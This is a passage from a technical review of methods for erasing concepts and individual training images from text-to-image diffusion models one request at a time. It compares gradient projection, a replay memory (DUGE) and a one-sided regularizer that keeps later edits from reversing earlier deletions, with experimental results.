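Spillover is still avoidable, because a larger edit can separate the two outputs. In the two-embedding example with a similarity of 0.9, $\|t-r\|$ is 0.45, so an edit that changes the target's output by $d$ and leaves the output for $r$ unchanged must be at least 2.2 times as large as $d$.

Their own remedy depends on such edits. A language model lists concepts related to the target, and the developer keeps those with similar text embeddings. If the rows of $R$ are these embeddings and $G$ is the gradient of the erasure loss for a key or value matrix, training uses the projected gradient

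$$G' = \left(I - R^\top(RR^\top)^{-1}R\right)G$$

Multiplying by $R$ gives $RG' = 0$, so a step along $G'$ doesn't change the layer's output for any listed concept. SepME and the double-projection method impose the same condition, but here it applies to each training step.

The guarantee holds for plain gradient descent but not automatically for Adam, the optimiser used for SepME, because Adam rescales each weight's step separately. For example, a protected embedding $(2,1)$ and a projected gradient $(1,-2)$ have a product of zero. But Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, in the direction $(1,-1)$, whose product with $(2,1)$ is 1. SepME avoids this by training coefficients inside the null space, where any step satisfies the constraint. A developer who uses Adam with gradient projection could project the final step instead of the gradient.

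Gradient projection gave the best in-domain retention in both the style and object series. In the object series, its cross-domain retention was slightly lower than that of merging or selective fine-tuning. Combining gradient projection with the other regularizers improved the overall score, which is the harmonic mean of erasure accuracy and the two retention scores.

The projection method does not use the benchmark's list of retained styles. But a language model asked for styles related to the target could still name some of them, so the test may partly measure how well the method protects listed concepts.

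Lee and colleagues repeated the tests in three other settings:

- *Sculpting Memory*, a method designed for erasing many concepts, started from much better results but also collapsed by the twelfth request. Gradient projection again helped most.
- When they erased six celebrities with Concept Ablation, the model deteriorated after just those six. Projection combined with selective fine-tuning worked best.
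- When they erased celebrities from SDXL with ESD, merging did better than projection, and using both did better still.

Projection also doesn't protect earlier erasures, because its list $R$ contains only related concepts that the developer wants to keep. A later edit could therefore bring an earlier target back. Adding the earlier targets to $R$ would preserve their erased outputs, much as SepME's iterative version does.

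### A small memory of examples

Decremental Unlearning without Generalization Erosion (DUGE) keeps examples of what the model should still draw. Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion*, combine three losses. The first erases the target by changing its attention maps. With $A_c$ for the original model's maps for the target prompt and $A_\varnothing$ for those of the empty prompt, the training target is

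$$A_\varnothing - (A_c - A_\varnothing)$$

This reverses the target's effect on attention, as ESD reverses its effect on the noise prediction. The second loss trains the model on a small memory of images that the original model generated from general captions. In the timed runs, the memory had 50 entries. The third is a penalty that keeps the model's weights close to those from the previous request, using a Kullback–Leibler divergence that treats the two sets of weights as probability distributions.

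During each erasure, the balance between the first two losses shifts from erasing the target towards the memory. Each erasure took about 25 minutes on one GPU.

Thakral and colleagues tested DUGE on Stable Diffusion 2 with four sets of five objects, erasing one object at a time. They also ran the method without the memory on the first set. The table shows the FID between the edited and original models' images for general captions, and the percentage accuracy on umbrellas. Umbrellas were the fifth target, so their accuracy should have stayed near the original 98.9 percent through the fourth request.

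| Requests | FID, attention loss only | With weight penalty | Full DUGE | Umbrellas, attention loss only | With weight penalty | Full DUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 66.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 94.9 |
| 4 | 250.7 | 248.5 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 85.6 |
| 5 | 347.0 | 351.4 | 3.8 | erased | erased | erased |

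The memory prevented the collapse and the weight penalty barely delayed it, much as in Selective Amnesia, where the penalty also failed without replay.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the improvement that Lee and colleagues got by penalizing the size of each update. DUGE's penalty has a weight of only 0.01 in the main experiments, and the ablation doesn't vary its strength, so a stronger penalty might have helped. Thakral and colleagues also didn't test the memory without the penalty, so the penalty may contribute nothing to the full method.

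With the baseline method, a later edit can undo an earlier one. The method fine-tunes the model to draw a different, randomly chosen object when given each target's name. In the second set, this reduced accuracy on parachutes to 1.7 percent at the fourth request. The fifth request replaced oranges with umbrellas, and accuracy on parachutes rose to 57.3 percent. Umbrellas and parachutes have similar shapes, so training on umbrellas may have restored some of what the model needs to draw a parachute. With DUGE, accuracy on parachutes rose only from 5.6 to 11 percent.

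There is less evidence on related concepts. Thakral and colleagues erased basketballs and then golf balls, and the classifier then recognised 65.5 percent of the tennis balls. They don't give the original model's accuracy on tennis balls, so the size of the loss is unclear. For other methods, they show sample images from two prompts. With ESD, the model no longer generated a violin after the second request or an aeroplane after the third, while with DUGE it still generated both after the fifth.

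A memory of general captions protects neighbouring concepts only if it happens to include them. Gradient projection protects a chosen set of neighbours but was slightly less effective at protecting distant concepts, so the two methods could complement each other. None of these experiments combines them.

### Stopping later edits from reversing earlier ones

*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a different task, in which a developer removes the influence of individual training images. After the developer deletes one photograph of a dog, the model should still draw dogs. These requests also arrive one at a time, and a later deletion can weaken an earlier one. Jeong and colleagues measured how closely the model could reproduce the first deleted image. The similarity fell after the deletion but sometimes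 rose again during later requests.

Their regularizer records what each deletion changed. Before and after the deletion, the developer runs the model on the same few noisy versions of the image. Let $y^-$ and $y^+$ be the noise predictions before and after, and $d = y^+ - y^-$. For a later prediction $y$ on the same input, the margin and the penalty are

$$m = \frac{\langle y-y^+,\,d\rangle}{\|d\|}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \max(-m,\,0)^2$$

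A negative margin means that the prediction has moved back towards its state before the deletion. There is no penalty for moving further in the direction of the deletion or perpendicular to it.

Suppose a deletion moved the prediction from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. If a later edit moves it to $(0.6,0.5)$, the margin is −0.4 and the penalty is 0.16. An ordinary prediction penalty would be 0.41 because it also includes the perpendicular change. At $(1.3,0.5)$, the one-sided penalty is zero and the ordinary one is 0.34.

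To limit storage, the developer keeps the newest record and a fixed number of older ones (two to four in the experiments). The method selects records whose margins respond to different weight changes, so that a few can represent many. But the records include noisy versions of the deleted images. At low noise levels, these can still show much of the picture, which could be a problem if someone requested the deletion for privacy.

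The main test deleted 48 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised, in three different orders. A deletion counts as successful if none of 16 new images for the same prompt is a memorised copy and their average quality is acceptable. Of the 144 deletions, 142 succeeded with the one-sided penalty, 135 with a penalty on any movement along $d$, and 133 with a penalty on every change in the prediction. ReTrack, the deletion method that the regularizer builds on, succeeded in 132 on its own, so penalising every change added almost nothing. The one-sided penalty did worse on another measure, because its new images were more similar to the deleted ones (0.149) than those from the other two penalties (0.106 and 0.116).

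On a model trained on celebrity faces, the one-sided penalty still helped after 100 deletions. With four older records, similarity to the deleted images was 0.465, versus 0.503 for ReTrack, and FID was 22.7 versus 27.4.

Jeong and colleagues' definition of success would also suit concept erasure. In the Stable Diffusion test, NegGrad, which trains the model to do badly on the deleted images, had the lowest similarity to them, but none of its deletions counted as successful because the images it generated were so poor. Such a model would score very well on Lee and colleagues' erasure measure.

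The penalty may need changes before it suits concepts. It doesn't limit how far later training can move predictions past the deletion point. This overshoot did serious damage in SepME's threshold tests, so a developer erasing concepts may want to penalise it as well as reversal. A concept also covers far more images and prompts than one memorised photograph, so a few noisy inputs may not represent it. The null-space constraint in SepME's iterative version is a stronger safeguard than the penalty for the exact prompts on its list.
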